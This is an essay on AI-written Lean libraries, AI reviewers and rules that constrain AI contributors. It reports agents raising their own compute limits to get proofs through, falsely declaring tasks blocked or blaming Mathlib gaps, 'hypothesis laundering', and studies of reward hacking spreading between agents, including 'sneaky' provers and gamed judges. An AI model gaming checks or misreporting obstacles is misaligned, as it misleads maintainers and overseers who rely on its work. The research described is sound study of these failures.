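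The project limits the size of pull requests and bans stacked ones, where a contributor builds on an earlier pull request that is still waiting for approval. Suppose one pull request defines a new kind of group and another proves twenty theorems about it. If reviewers reject the definition, any work they have done on the theorems is wasted. Under the ban, the definition has to be in the library before anyone submits the theorems. Reviewers can then assess each change by itself, but a long development has to be added one piece at a time.

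The project has built a service that reviews every pull request automatically, but it is currently switched off. Contributors instead run the reviews from the command line and can use their own Claude or Codex subscriptions. The review program ignores their personal settings so that others can reproduce the result. The standard program for contributors gives reviewing and maintenance priority over new mathematics.

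Tau Ceti concentrates on foundational material, roughly what graduate students in a subject would know. If someone registers a credible plan to formalise recent research, the project keeps the relevant results off its roadmaps. It goes further for students and is willing to delete material from the library if it conflicts with a student's project. This is considerate, but it means users cannot count on every theorem staying in the library.

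The founders accept that AI-written definitions are untrustworthy at first. Like Commelin, they expect trust to come from people and AI systems proving more theorems with the definitions and connecting them to other parts of mathematics. They are also working on tools for quickly auditing long chains of definitions.

### Lean Pool and merely-true

Lean Pool admits whole projects instead of individual lemmas. Vasily Ilin and Justin Asher started it, and AI agents now search for finished projects to import. Of its 211 projects in September 2026, 70 had proofs written by people, 102 by AI systems and 39 by both. A project must be a complete formalisation of a named, known result, use only Lean's three usual axioms and carry a permissive licence. It also needs a card that credits the authors and pairs each main theorem with an informal statement. An auditor can start from these pairs.

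After the linters ran, a language model judged each submission's faithfulness, novelty, significance, sources and code quality. Ilin's paper on the project, most of which AI wrote, reports that the two verdicts agreed in 37 of 69 pairs of reviews of the same pull request, or 54 per cent. Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, because the code or the reviewing model could have changed between reviews. Nobody independently checked whether the verdicts were right.

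Reviewing large projects was also expensive. Early reviews, which gave the model only limited text, cost a median of 20 cents at list prices. A later version split large submissions so that the model could read more of them, and six reviews with it cost a median of $89. The maintainers had switched the service off by 21 September. Lean Pool's README still lists a language-model review as a condition of entry. It also lists 406 projects and 14.9 million lines, up from 3.2 million lines in the paper, so more than three-quarters of the text arrived after the period whose reviews Ilin analysed.

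The merely-true proposal would admit material without review. According to the version that thequantummilkman quotes, the library would automatically merge any pull request that builds and contains no `sorry` and no added axiom. Morrison and Commelin would rely on reputation instead. Only accounts with an identifiable link to a person, laboratory or company could contribute, and anyone who vandalised the library or fought edit wars would face increasingly long suspensions. Contributors could rewrite or delete one another's work.

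The empty Fejér definition would meet all these conditions. So would a change to someone else's definition that altered what the theorems meant without breaking any proofs. Reputation discourages sabotage, but it does little against mistakes made by an honest contributor's AI system.

Morrison said in February 2026 that the library had never launched. A similar project, unsorry, uses AI agents that pick a Lean statement that still has a `sorry`, try to prove it, check the proof with the kernel and merge it automatically. This is safer than merely-true in one respect, because the agents start from statements already in the repository. Somebody still has to make sure those statements are faithful.

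thequantummilkman suggested replacing arguments about quality with a formula that combines proof length, linter warnings and compilation time, and merging only changes that improve the score. The blogger expected the best library by such a measure to look odd, and the formula to need repeated adjustment.

### The values in "How to Formalize All of Mathematics"

In October 2026 Avigad and colleagues set out what they want from any large formalisation effort. Alonso (2026), in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, summarises their ten values, which they adapted from a Mathlib document:

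1. Build on libraries that people manage, above all Mathlib.
2. Cover mathematics thoroughly and broadly.
3. Avoid duplicates, and make theorems general.
4. Review additions in public.
5. Publish the code freely, in a form that works with other code.
6. Stay compatible with every version of Lean and Mathlib.
7. Be willing to change things.
8. Document and organise the material.
9. Link it to the existing literature.
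10. Set standards and keep to them, instead of accepting bad code to fix later.

Programs can enforce some of these, such as compatibility and open licences, and can at least check that documentation exists. Avoiding duplicates and choosing the right level of generality need a reviewer who knows the library. The values also conflict. Mathlib gives up breadth to keep its standards, because its reviewers can read only a limited amount. Lean Pool gains breadth by accepting independent projects, which may define the same notion in different ways.

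Merely-true would conflict with at least the values on duplicates, review, documentation and standards. Morrison and Commelin, who proposed merely-true, also signed the October text, so they either changed their minds or never meant it to be more than an experiment. In their proposal, they had warned users to expect very little maintenance, quality or longevity.

Avigad and colleagues argue that a poor formalisation of known results is worse than none, because it wastes money and can discourage good research and disrupt the habits that research depends on. The two cases they discuss give this only limited support, since the sphere-packing team and Buzzard's Fermat project both carried on after AI systems had finished the proofs. But both projects were already well under way by then. Birkbeck worries about people who never start, who are much harder to count.

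The group still expects that most of mathematics could be formalized within three years, perhaps sooner. At that scale, AI systems would have to do most of the reviewing. The group wants resources for Tau Ceti and FormalFrontier, and a non-profit platform that leaves mathematicians in control of the tools.

### Testing AI reviewers

Xie and colleagues tested whether AI systems can tell when a Mathlib pull request is ready to merge. They collected 15,895 versions of past pull requests, all of which had passed the build. Mathlib had accepted 11,409 of these versions, and the other 4,486 were later revised or never merged. The systems saw the code and Mathlib's guidelines, and in later rounds also linter results and the author's description. They never saw the reviewers' comments.

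Two coding agents, which could also search the library, each judged 500 ready and 500 unready versions. With all the available information, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, approved 92 per cent of the ready versions and rejected only 12 per cent of the unready ones. It approved 875 versions in total, including about 415 of the 500 unready ones. Its approval therefore did very little to filter out unready code, which made up 50 per cent of what it received and 47 per cent of what it approved.

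There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Xie and colleagues ran Codex with its reasoning turned off. The other agent, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, had five minutes per case and failed to return a usable answer in 44 per cent of cases. "Unready" is also a rough label, because a contributor may have revised a version for a trivial reason. The researchers examined 30 pull requests that Mathlib never merged and found a documented technical objection to only 20. No human experts took the same test, so nobody knows what a good score would be.

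A correct rejection can also rest on a wrong reason. Xie and colleagues compared 12 correct rejections with what the human reviewers had written. Codex identified the actual problem in two of its three cases and part of it in the other. Claude Code found part of the problem in all three of its cases. The remaining six rejections came from two smaller models, and their reasons were either unrelated to the reviewers' objections or unsupported, so an author who followed them would fix the wrong thing.

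*ProofJudge* (Caldwell 2026) got better results with newer models and an easier question. For each of 218 declarations from different Mathlib pull requests, Caldwell took the version that reviewers had sent back and the version they later accepted. An AI judge, which could search the library as it stood at the time, scored each version separately from 1 to 10 on its use of existing results, its use of automation, its structure, the quality of its statement and its adherence to Mathlib's conventions. The judge was counted as right if it gave the accepted version the higher total.

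| Judge | Preferred the accepted version | Cost per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.8% | $1.39 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.2% | $0.19 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 70.2% | $0.14 |
| Inkling Small | 69.3% | $0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 68.7% | $0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 63.5% | $0.03 |

Random guessing would score 50 per cent. In one example, a contributor proved from scratch a fact about closed maps that was already in Mathlib. The accepted version cites the existing result in one line. All the judges, including Sonnet 5, marked the original proof down. A linter could not have done this, because finding the existing result takes some understanding of what it means.

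Sonnet 5's lead may be partly an artefact of how the test cases were chosen. Caldwell used the same model to select pull requests whose two versions differed significantly, so the test favours differences that Sonnet 5 can detect. The judges were also inconsistent. When Caldwell reran a judge on the same declarations, between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts flipped.

Choosing the better of two versions is also easier than deciding whether to admit one. In each of Caldwell's pairs, the better version exists because a human reviewer asked for it. In a library without human reviewers, an AI system has to notice from the first draft alone that something is missing. It also needs a threshold for acceptance, which Caldwell did not test.

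AI reviewers do well when somebody has spelled out the task. In *APE-Bench* (2025), which tests edits to Mathlib that follow written instructions, the majority verdict of three AI judges matched a human expert's in 90.6 per cent of cases. Tau Ceti's roadmaps and rubrics give its reviewers some of this guidance, but a roadmap that lists the theory of reductive groups as a goal leaves open most of the choices that Buzzard found difficult.

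Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle for short declarations. With Sonnet 5, scoring one version costs about 70 cents, so a single pass over Tau Ceti's 366,101 declarations would cost roughly $255,000. Several passes would even out some of the inconsistency. For now, the evidence supports Joseph Myers's suggestion in the February debate that AI systems take over the more mechanical parts of Mathlib's reviews, leaving maintainers more time for the rest. Xie and colleagues also see their systems as advisory, with a person still having to confirm the verdicts.

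### Errors that author and reviewer share

Repeated reviews help only with mistakes that vary from one run to the next. Suppose a reviewer misses one wrong definition in ten. If a second reviewer has the same miss rate but its misses are unrelated to the first's, the two together miss one in a hundred. If both are copies of the same model and misread definitions in the same way, they still miss one in ten, however often they run.

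The author's own mistakes raise the same problem. A textbook might use "natural number" for the positive integers without saying so, and a model formalising the book might include 0 because Lean's natural numbers do. A reviewer built on the same model may make the same assumption and find nothing wrong. It would probably be better at catching a clumsy proof or a missing docstring, since that doesn't depend on reading the book correctly.

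Tau Ceti runs this risk because contributors can use Claude or Codex for both the author and reviewer agents. Having one company's model review the other's work should help, but the two models may share habits learned from similar training data. In Meta's textbook project, AI systems did most of the checking, and faulty statements still got through.

None of the tests above measures how often author and reviewer share an error. Caldwell and Xie and colleagues used the history of Mathlib, where human reviewers had supplied the right answers. A direct test would plant known mistakes in definitions, including some that AI authors have made. It would then compare the number caught by reviewers from the author's model family with the number caught by reviewers from other families. Tau Ceti's prototypes for comparing reviewers, which use human and AI judges, could serve this purpose.

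### The four arrangements compared

For an auditor, the most important difference between these libraries is whether a person has read the definitions. Only Mathlib requires this before admitting new material, so auditors of the other libraries have to read the definitions themselves.

| Library | Who writes | Who reviews | What the checks cover | What users can expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | people, who must disclose and understand any AI-written code | volunteers, with final approval by a maintainer | build and linters, then human judgement of definitions, generality and fit | one integrated library whose definitions a person has read |
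| Tau Ceti | AI systems, following human roadmaps | AI systems, using human rubrics | build, linters, axioms and speed, then AI verdicts on eleven topics | one integrated library, with tagged versions that have passed a security audit |
| Lean Pool | people and AI systems | a language model, with maintainers overseeing merges | build, linters, axioms, licence and project card, then an AI verdict on fit and significance | separate finished projects that keep working with current Mathlib |
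| Merely-true (proposal) | anyone with an approved account, mainly AI systems | nobody | build, no `sorry`, no added axioms | proved statements, in files that may vanish at the next update |

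## Which rules constrain an AI contributor

When no person reads an addition before it is merged, what AI systems add depends on the library's rules and how strongly those rules constrain them. One way to test a rule is to imagine an agent that only wants its submissions accepted. The rule is a constraint if it changes what this agent submits, and guidance if it works only when the agent shares the rule's purpose.

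The ban on `sorry` is a constraint, because the agent has to finish the proof or give up. Advice to state lemmas in their natural generality is guidance, since a special case also compiles. Many rules mix the two. A docstring rule, for example, makes the agent write some text but doesn't ensure that the text is true or useful. A reviewer can turn guidance into a constraint, but only to the extent that the reviewer notices breaches. In the test by Xie and colleagues, Codex rejected 12 per cent of the unready versions, so it would have done little to constrain whoever wrote the rest.

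Few real agents are that single-minded, and most follow most of their instructions. But maintainers can't inspect an agent's aims, and the usual training for theorem-proving models rewards any proof that compiles. Fu and colleagues argue that this encourages monolithic proofs and definitions made for a single problem. Guidance can also fail when an agent is willing to follow it but can't tell a good definition from a bad one.

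### The Grothendieck vanishing study

*Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (Ilin and Nugent, 2026) follows one AI-written proof of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a graduate-level result in algebraic geometry, through two expert reviews. A sheaf of abelian groups attaches a group to each open part of a space, and its cohomology groups measure how far data on the parts fail to fit together over the whole. The theorem is that on a Noetherian space, the kind mostly used in algebraic geometry, the cohomology groups are zero in every degree above the space's dimension.

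Ilin and Nugent wrote the Lean statement by hand, using only definitions already in Mathlib, so that Claude Code could not make the theorem trivial by choosing convenient definitions. They gave it a proof from a standard textbook and told it to follow that proof. After nine days it had written about 5,000 lines with no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The result had the structure they expected, which they call remarkable for a system with so little human help.

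The agent ran into trouble with Lean's limits on computation during those nine days. Lean measures computation in units called heartbeats and by default stops processing a declaration after 200,000. An author can raise the limit with one line in the file. The agent did this repeatedly over several days, at times to 12.8 million (64 times the default), and the project still didn't compile reliably. One of the researchers then told it to keep going until everything compiled under the default limit. Removing the higher limits broke many proofs, and the number of gaps rose from 3 to 24. The agent recovered by storing the results of slow instance searches and splitting large proofs into named lemmas.

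The default limit did not constrain the agent while the agent could raise it in its own submission. An instruction not to raise it was enough in this case, but a script that rejects raised limits would also constrain an agent that ignored instructions. The easiest way to comply with the rule is to break up a long proof, which also helps readers.

One of the two authors, an expert in Lean and Mathlib, then spent a week reviewing the code as a contribution to a library. Claude and Codex spent about two weeks working through the resulting checklist, shortening the code and tidying its names and docstrings. In long unattended runs, the agents tended to declare a task blocked or blame a gap in Mathlib until the prompts prohibited both. The expert then reviewed the result.

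The agents had met the reviewer's specific requests. Several theorems had assumed a short exact sequence (a standard way of relating three sheaves) that came from one particular construction, although they were true for any short exact sequence, and the agents removed the restriction. Elsewhere, the first version proved only that *y* = 0 if *x* = 0, because the main proof needed no more. The agents proved that *x* = *y* instead, even where this meant a lot of rewriting. But apart from a few artificial changes, they found no generalisations beyond those the reviewer had listed.

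The agents' definitions stayed poor, and the reviewer judged only one of the 62 well made. That one, `TopCat.closedIncl`, is the inclusion of a closed part into a space. Mathlib already had the same construction for open parts, and the agent had probably copied its interface. Another definition, `sheafH_filtered_colimit_h1_sectionsFunctor`, is equivalent to Mathlib's `sheafSections` and has nothing to do with the cohomology or the colimits in its name. The agent probably named it after the place where it needed the definition. A third only names the condition that *n* is less than the dimension, which can keep `simp` from recognising an ordinary inequality.

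The reviewer had also asked for an interface to sheaf cohomology, because the first version kept unfolding Mathlib's definition. The agents wrote one, and the files that used it became cleaner. But they added a lemma whenever a proof needed one, which produced almost 800 lines of mostly over-specific facts. A person would have looked for a few basic properties. The agents did better with the dimension of a space, which is a much simpler notion.

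Ilin and Nugent attribute the difference to whether a request has a clear test of completion. An agent can tell when it has deleted a wrapper or renamed a file. Whether a definition is good depends on what people will later want to do with it, and nothing in the current project measures that. The study covers one theorem and the models of spring 2026, and the reviewer was an author who knew which version was which. The 62 definitions matter to anyone who wants to build on the other 5,000 lines, but someone who audits only the vanishing theorem can ignore them all because its statement doesn't depend on them.

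### What each practice can enforce

The same questions apply to the practices that earlier sections described.

| Practice | Can a program decide it? | Can an agent comply without helping a reader? | What does failure cost an auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target statement | yes in Lean, down to every definition it depends on; only the wording in Isabelle and Rocq | hardly, if the statement is faithful, though the proof may be unreadable | the theorem may mean something else |
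| Ban on new axioms | yes | yes, by making the unproved claim a hypothesis of the theorem | every theorem that uses the axiom is in doubt, but an axiom report finds them |
| Limit on new definitions | the number, but not whether each one is needed | yes, by writing the content out in full in every statement | more definitions to read, any of which may be wrong |
| Required docstrings | only that text exists and has the right format | yes, with a vague or false description | lost time, or a mistaken belief about a definition |
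| Naming rules | mostly spelling | yes, with a well-spelled name that misleads | failed searches and unnoticed duplicates |
| Size limits | yes | yes, by cutting a file or proof at an arbitrary point | longer reading, but no change in what a theorem means |
| Import rules | yes | yes, by proving a result again instead of importing it | more files to check for hostile code |

Fixed statements and the ban on axioms are enough to let strangers' agents work on a project. *Choir* (Qi and Weber, 2026) describes a system that relies on both. A coordinating agent publishes statements with their proofs missing, and volunteers' agents claim them and send back proofs. A program rebuilds each submission from source and rejects any that adds an axiom, leaves an undeclared gap or changes the published statement. It applies the rules as they stood before the submission, so a contributor can't pass a check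 by loosening it in the same pull request. Tau Ceti similarly checks for attempts to suppress its linters.

In Lean, Choir can use comparator to confirm that the statement and all its definitional dependencies are unchanged. Isabelle and Rocq have no equivalent yet, so Choir compares only the text of the statement. An agent could leave that text alone but add a contradictory assumption to the surrounding code, which would let it prove anything, and only a reviewer would catch this. Even in Lean, an unchanged statement may still misrepresent the intended result, and in Choir an AI agent writes the statements under a person's supervision.

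*Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (2026) calls it "hypothesis laundering" to get around a ban on axioms by adding assumptions to the main theorem. The project also guards against "definition drift", where a formal concept moves away from the one in the source. Its reviewing agent passes a change only if it alters only proofs, uses no extra axioms and has no serious fault of style or naming. These conditions prevent both problems in existing statements, but a library that accepted only such changes could never add new definitions or theorems.

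A library needs new definitions to grow, and a total ban on them would have stopped the vanishing project, whose proof needed notions that Mathlib lacked. A cap on the number of new definitions would be easy to evade. A more promising rule would let agents add definitions freely for use inside proofs, but require a person to approve any definition that a public statement depends on. A program can identify these definitions. *Numina Fuse* (2026), which describes a system for formalising with AI agents, recommends a similar division of labour, in which people review definitions, main theorems and each release, and write the standards that agents follow, but no longer check intermediate lemmas. In a library like Tau Ceti, where other files may use almost any lemma, people would still have to approve a great many definitions.

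The remaining rules in the table mostly govern form. A linter could flag the underscores in `sheafH_filtered_colimit_h1_sectionsFunctor`, and an agent could satisfy it with `sheafHFilteredColimitH1SectionsFunctor`, which is just as misleading. Tau Ceti enforces many such rules, yet Asher and Pellegrino found that its proofs and private declarations still differ markedly from Mathlib's. Before adopting a rule, maintainers could ask what the least effort needed to satisfy it would produce. An agent could meet the heartbeat limit by splitting a proof into smaller pieces, or a docstring rule by writing out the definition's name as a sentence.

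### A quality score for merely-true

Ilin and Nugent's agents spent part of their time in a loop that tried only to reduce the number of lines while keeping the project compiling. It removed real redundancy, but the definitions stayed as poor as before. The score that thequantummilkman proposed for merely-true is more elaborate. Lower is better:

score = log *T* + log *W* + log *P* + log *C*

*T* is the number of Lean tokens in the library, and *W* is the number of linter warnings. *P* is the sum of the squares of the proof lengths in tokens, and *C* is the number of processor cycles needed to compile the library on a standard machine. Since a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, a change would be accepted exactly when it lowers *T* × *W* × *P* × *C*.

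Suppose a library holds a single theorem with a 20-token statement and a 100-token proof. Then *T* is 120, *P* is 100² = 10,000, and their product is 1,200,000. An agent cuts the proof in half at an arbitrary line and turns the first half into a lemma. The lemma has a 50-token proof and a 35-token statement, because it has to repeat everything the proof assumed at that point. The main proof keeps its other 50 tokens and needs 5 more to cite the lemma. *T* rises to 160, but *P* falls to 50² + 55² = 5,525 and their product to 884,000. If the warnings and the compile time stay the same, the score improves by about 0.31 (using natural logarithms), and the library merges the change.

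The squares sensibly reward authors for splitting long proofs. A cut that produced a useful general lemma would also score well, but the formula can't distinguish it from the arbitrary cut. Giving the agent's lemma a better name than `aux_1` wouldn't raise the score either, because any name counts as one token. Fu and colleagues avoid using the number of lemmas as a measure of quality for the same reason, and call the likely result "fake modularity".

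Because the score uses logarithms, going from two warnings to one improves it as much as halving the number of tokens in the library. With no warnings, log *W* is minus infinity, and no further change can improve the score. A new theorem raises *T*, *P* and *C*, so the rule would normally block pure additions and accept deletions. The blogger was mainly thinking of rewrites of existing proofs, and the rule makes sense only for rewrites that keep every statement.

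Small changes to the formula would fix these last faults. The arbitrary cut is harder to rule out, because someone has to judge whether a lemma is worth having. Existing tools mostly optimise what is easy to measure. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) reports shortening proofs by an average of 87 per cent on one set of competition problems and 57 per cent on another. *Lean Refactor* (2026) lets users trade length against compile time and compatibility with particular versions of Lean and Mathlib. Maintainers benefit from proofs that are short, quick to compile and compatible, but such proofs can still be hard to follow.

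### Cheating that spreads between agents

Guidance may also weaken once agents can see that others have ignored it and succeeded. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. This ban was only guidance, because the automatic check accepted any program that passed the visible tests. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example with code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

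Agents working alone cheated in 7 per cent of cases. In teams, each agent could open a file of its teammates' earlier submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Agents also cheated more when they were merely told how acceptance worked. Of 68 lone agents told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty file and were not told this.

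Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats also cheated. A note that an audit had reversed an acceptance cut the cheating rate from 96 to 68 per cent. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. Among agents that saw a warning, 20 per cent cheated when the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent when it was labelled "accepted".

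Most of these experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The other OpenAI models that Vaid tried also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, as did two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to make four open models cheat. They found that the cheating spread to agents that shared code and plans with these models, including stronger agents. According to Vaid, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in that study, so the differences between models may depend on the setting.

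The results carry over to formal libraries only in part. The kernel is a much better check than a faulty test, so imitation won't spread proofs of false theorems unless the kernel has a bug. Vaid's agents also had no honest way to pass, whereas an agent adding to a library usually does. The parallel is with rules that a submission can satisfy literally without serving their purpose. If a reviewer accepts an empty definition such as Paris's `FejerKernelIdentity`, the next agent that has to state a difficult identity may look for an example to follow and find that definition on the master branch, where everything has already been accepted. Vaid names code repositories as a possible channel but didn't test one. A direct test would plant some empty definitions in a copy of a library and compare how many new ones agents write there and in a clean copy.

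Some of Vaid's results suggest that the effect might fade. Within one conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent for agents that started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent, close to the baseline. Library agents often start afresh too, but they can still read the accepted code, which is a reason to delete a bad definition promptly instead of only flagging it.

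Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. Maintainers could do something similar by keeping a private set of test lemmas, such as "1 is not prime", and merging a definition only after another agent has proved them from it. This would turn part of the guidance on definitions into a constraint. The tests would gradually become less useful, since each rejection gives the next author a hint about what they contain.

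### Training for legibility

Rules would matter less if AI systems wrote legibly without them. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train models to write legibly, using grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. They first trained a model only to get the answers right. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct did worse than they had with solutions the model wrote before this training.

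The researchers then trained two models against each other in rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that do.
3. The new solutions go into the verifier's training data, and the next round begins.

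Over the rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and people judged their correctness more reliably. By the end, they were as easy to check as the original model's solutions and correct much more often. The model trained only for correctness was still more accurate, a gap the researchers call the "legibility tax". A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's training compute worked well, but legibility was poor when the verifier had a ten-thousandth or was as large as the prover.

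Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, divide the work between two models. A solver learns only to find the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution to be easier to check, keeping the same answer. The translated solutions were right 56.9 per cent of the time, compared with 57.0 per cent for the solver's and 22.3 per cent for Kim and Lee's version of the older method. Kirchner and colleagues found a much smaller gap for the older method, roughly 60 against 80 per cent, so the comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage. Kim and Lee also used small models and didn't ask people to check the solutions.

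The division suits formal proofs because the kernel can check whatever proof the translator writes, so legibility need not reduce accuracy. Definitions are harder to train on because they don't come with known correct answers to check against. Trainers could perhaps create these by altering definitions from Mathlib. A sneaky author would write a convincing docstring for the altered definition, and a verifier would have to distinguish that definition from the original. None of these studies tried this.

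Agents could also be trained on reviewers' verdicts. Xie and colleagues suggest drawing the rewards from Mathlib's history of accepted and revised pull requests. But an agent could learn to exploit an unreliable judge. When Kirchner and colleagues trained provers purely to convince a verifier, some got fewer than 20 per cent of their answers right. A judge as lenient as Codex was in the test on Mathlib would be even easier to exploit.

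*Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) judges a library by how well others can use it. In its benchmark, which covers ordinary software, an agent designs a library and three weaker models then write programs with it. Each program's score is the square of the share of tests it passes, multiplied by a measure of its simplicity relative to an expert's solution. A program that passes every test at one and a half times the expert's size scores about 0.67, slightly more than a program of the expert's size that passes 80 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5's libraries averaged 48.9 out of 100, and the established human-written libraries averaged 46.6. In a sample of cases where programs were longer than necessary, the cause was a rigid or awkward interface in 64 per cent and a missing feature in 14 per cent.

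A Lean version could score a new definition and its lemmas by how much they shorten other agents' later proofs. This would be harder to game than a rule about docstrings or line counts, because the author would have to make the library useful to somebody else. But the users in the benchmark are AI systems, whose needs may differ from people's. When Orlanski and colleagues told a designer to work with agent users in mind and to test its library on them, the programs became simpler, but the library shared fewer names with the established one. Agents can quickly search for an unfamiliar name, but a person who knows the conventions could no longer guess it.

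## Whether formal checking can replace understanding

Naming rules, reviews and training for legibility all take effort, which is worthwhile only if people need to follow what AI systems write. Some researchers doubt that anyone needs to follow a proof that the kernel has accepted. Whether they are right depends on what a reader is trying to understand.

### Statements, proofs and libraries

This theorem is about the square root of 2:

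```
theorem sqrt2_irrational : ¬ ∃ q : ℚ, q * q = 2 := …
```

A person understands the statement if they know that `ℚ` stands for the rational numbers, or fractions, and that the theorem therefore means that no fraction has a square of 2.

Understanding the proof means knowing why no fraction has a square equal to 2. Suppose *a*/*b* were such a fraction, in lowest terms. Then *a*² = 2*b*², so *a*² is even, and *a* must be even too because odd numbers have odd squares. Writing *a* as 2*c* gives *b*² = 2*c*², so *b* is even for the same reason. But the numerator and denominator of a fraction in lowest terms can't both be even.

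Understanding the library means knowing how its parts fit together well enough to change them. For instance, a maintainer has to judge whether this theorem should mention `ℚ` or use a general notion of irrational number, and what would break if someone later changed that notion. Joseph Myers describes this kind of knowledge in *Discussion* (2025), a thread by Buzzard, Rute and colleagues about AI-written proofs. Myers borrows the computer scientist Peter Naur's idea that programmers not only write a program's text but also build a shared picture of why it is designed as it is. Mathlib's contributors similarly learn why one way of expressing a concept works better than another, and what its drawbacks are.

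People often have one kind of understanding without the others. Many who understand the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem could not follow a page of its proof. A number theorist may know the proof well without knowing how Mathlib arranges the definitions the proof needs.

### The argument for replacement

*The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) recommends that users concentrate on formalising the right objects and leave the proofs to AI systems, whose output can "essentially be trusted in this setting". As an argument that people need not read proofs, this has three premises:

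1. Once the kernel has accepted a proof, the risk that the formal statement is false is negligible.
2. People know that the formal statement is faithful.
3. Assurance that the theorem is true is all that anyone wants from its proof.

If all of these hold, nobody needs to read the proof. But somebody still has to understand the statement to know that it is faithful. The argument also does not settle whether anyone has to understand the library.

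### The dispute of 1979

Computer scientists had a similar argument about programs almost fifty years ago. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) attacked program verification, the formal proof that a program meets its specification (a precise description of what it should do). Supporters of verification wanted programming to be more like mathematics, but the three replied that mathematicians don't come to believe theorems through formal derivations.

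In their account, a proof is a message. A mathematician explains it to a colleague at a blackboard, writes it up if the colleague finds it interesting, and sends it to a journal. Readers put it into their own words, generalise it, use it in other proofs and connect it with other fields. As they do so, confidence in the theorem grows, and other mathematicians find the errors that come to light. Verifications are too long and dull to read, so they go through none of this, and people can only believe them blindly or not at all.

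Some of their own examples show how slowly this process can work. In 1879 Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Heawood found the flaw only eleven years later. An American and a Japanese group of topologists once announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group conceded only after a third group's proof supported the Americans. If the two groups could have written their proofs in a formal language, a sound kernel would have rejected at least one of them at once.

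Readers replied within months in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). The longest reply came from W. D. Maurer, who compared a verifier to a compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions. Programmers trust the compiler and never read its output. Maurer also disputed the claim that verifications never excite anyone. A colleague had been unable to prove that a short sorting program always stops, because its position in the list kept moving back and forth. Maurer thought of a proof a mile down the motorway and drove back to tell the colleague. It combined the number of out-of-order pairs with the program's current position in a formula whose value falls at every step but never goes below zero.

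De Millo and colleagues answered that this example supported their side. They said Maurer could mull over an eleven-line program because it was compact and interesting, but nobody would do that for the part of an accounting system that prints reports. They seem right, because Maurer drove back to share an idea that fits in a sentence, and the formal verification was a separate, much longer text.

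De Millo and colleagues were wrong about whether verification could work when they predicted that, for real programs, the verifier's message "will never read 'VERIFIED'". *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) reports that by 2009 there were correctness proofs for hardware components, optimising compilers and parts of operating systems. De Millo and colleagues had also complained that there was no objective evidence that verification did better than ordinary testing, but some appeared later. When Lipton (2019) looked back at their paper with mixed feelings in *A Polemical Overreach?*, a reader replied by citing CompCert, a compiler whose middle part has a formal proof of correctness. Researchers had tested many compilers with randomly generated programs and found bugs in every one, but they found none in CompCert's verified part after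 about six years of processor time.

Verification was also expensive in 1979, when Maurer offered to prove a two-page cheque-printing program correct for about $10,000. According to Kallel and El Louadi, OpenAI reported a computing cost of under $2,000 per problem for the ten mathematical results of August 2026.

Kallel and El Louadi conclude that the 1979 paper was wrong to call mechanical checking futile but right that unread proofs convince no one. The second conclusion goes too far, since mathematicians accept OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result mainly because of a Lean proof that few of them have read.

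### Whether the check can be trusted

DeMillo and Lipton returned to the subject after OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) groups their objections under specification, regress and utility. Regress is the problem of who checks the checker, so it concerns the premise that a checker's acceptance of a proof makes error negligible.

Much of their anger is about manuscripts that no kernel had accepted. They put the number of papers with Lean proofs at 162, or 22 per cent of the release. That is about half the share that Buzzard gave on his blog for papers with some Lean code. They argue that releases like this force mathematicians to spend their limited time sorting good results from bad for a company, and they report that OpenAI had to withdraw or revise several papers because of errors. They don't say whether any of those papers had a Lean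 proof. The complaint is fair for unchecked manuscripts, and the argument for replacement can't be used to answer it, because its first premise doesn't apply to those manuscripts.

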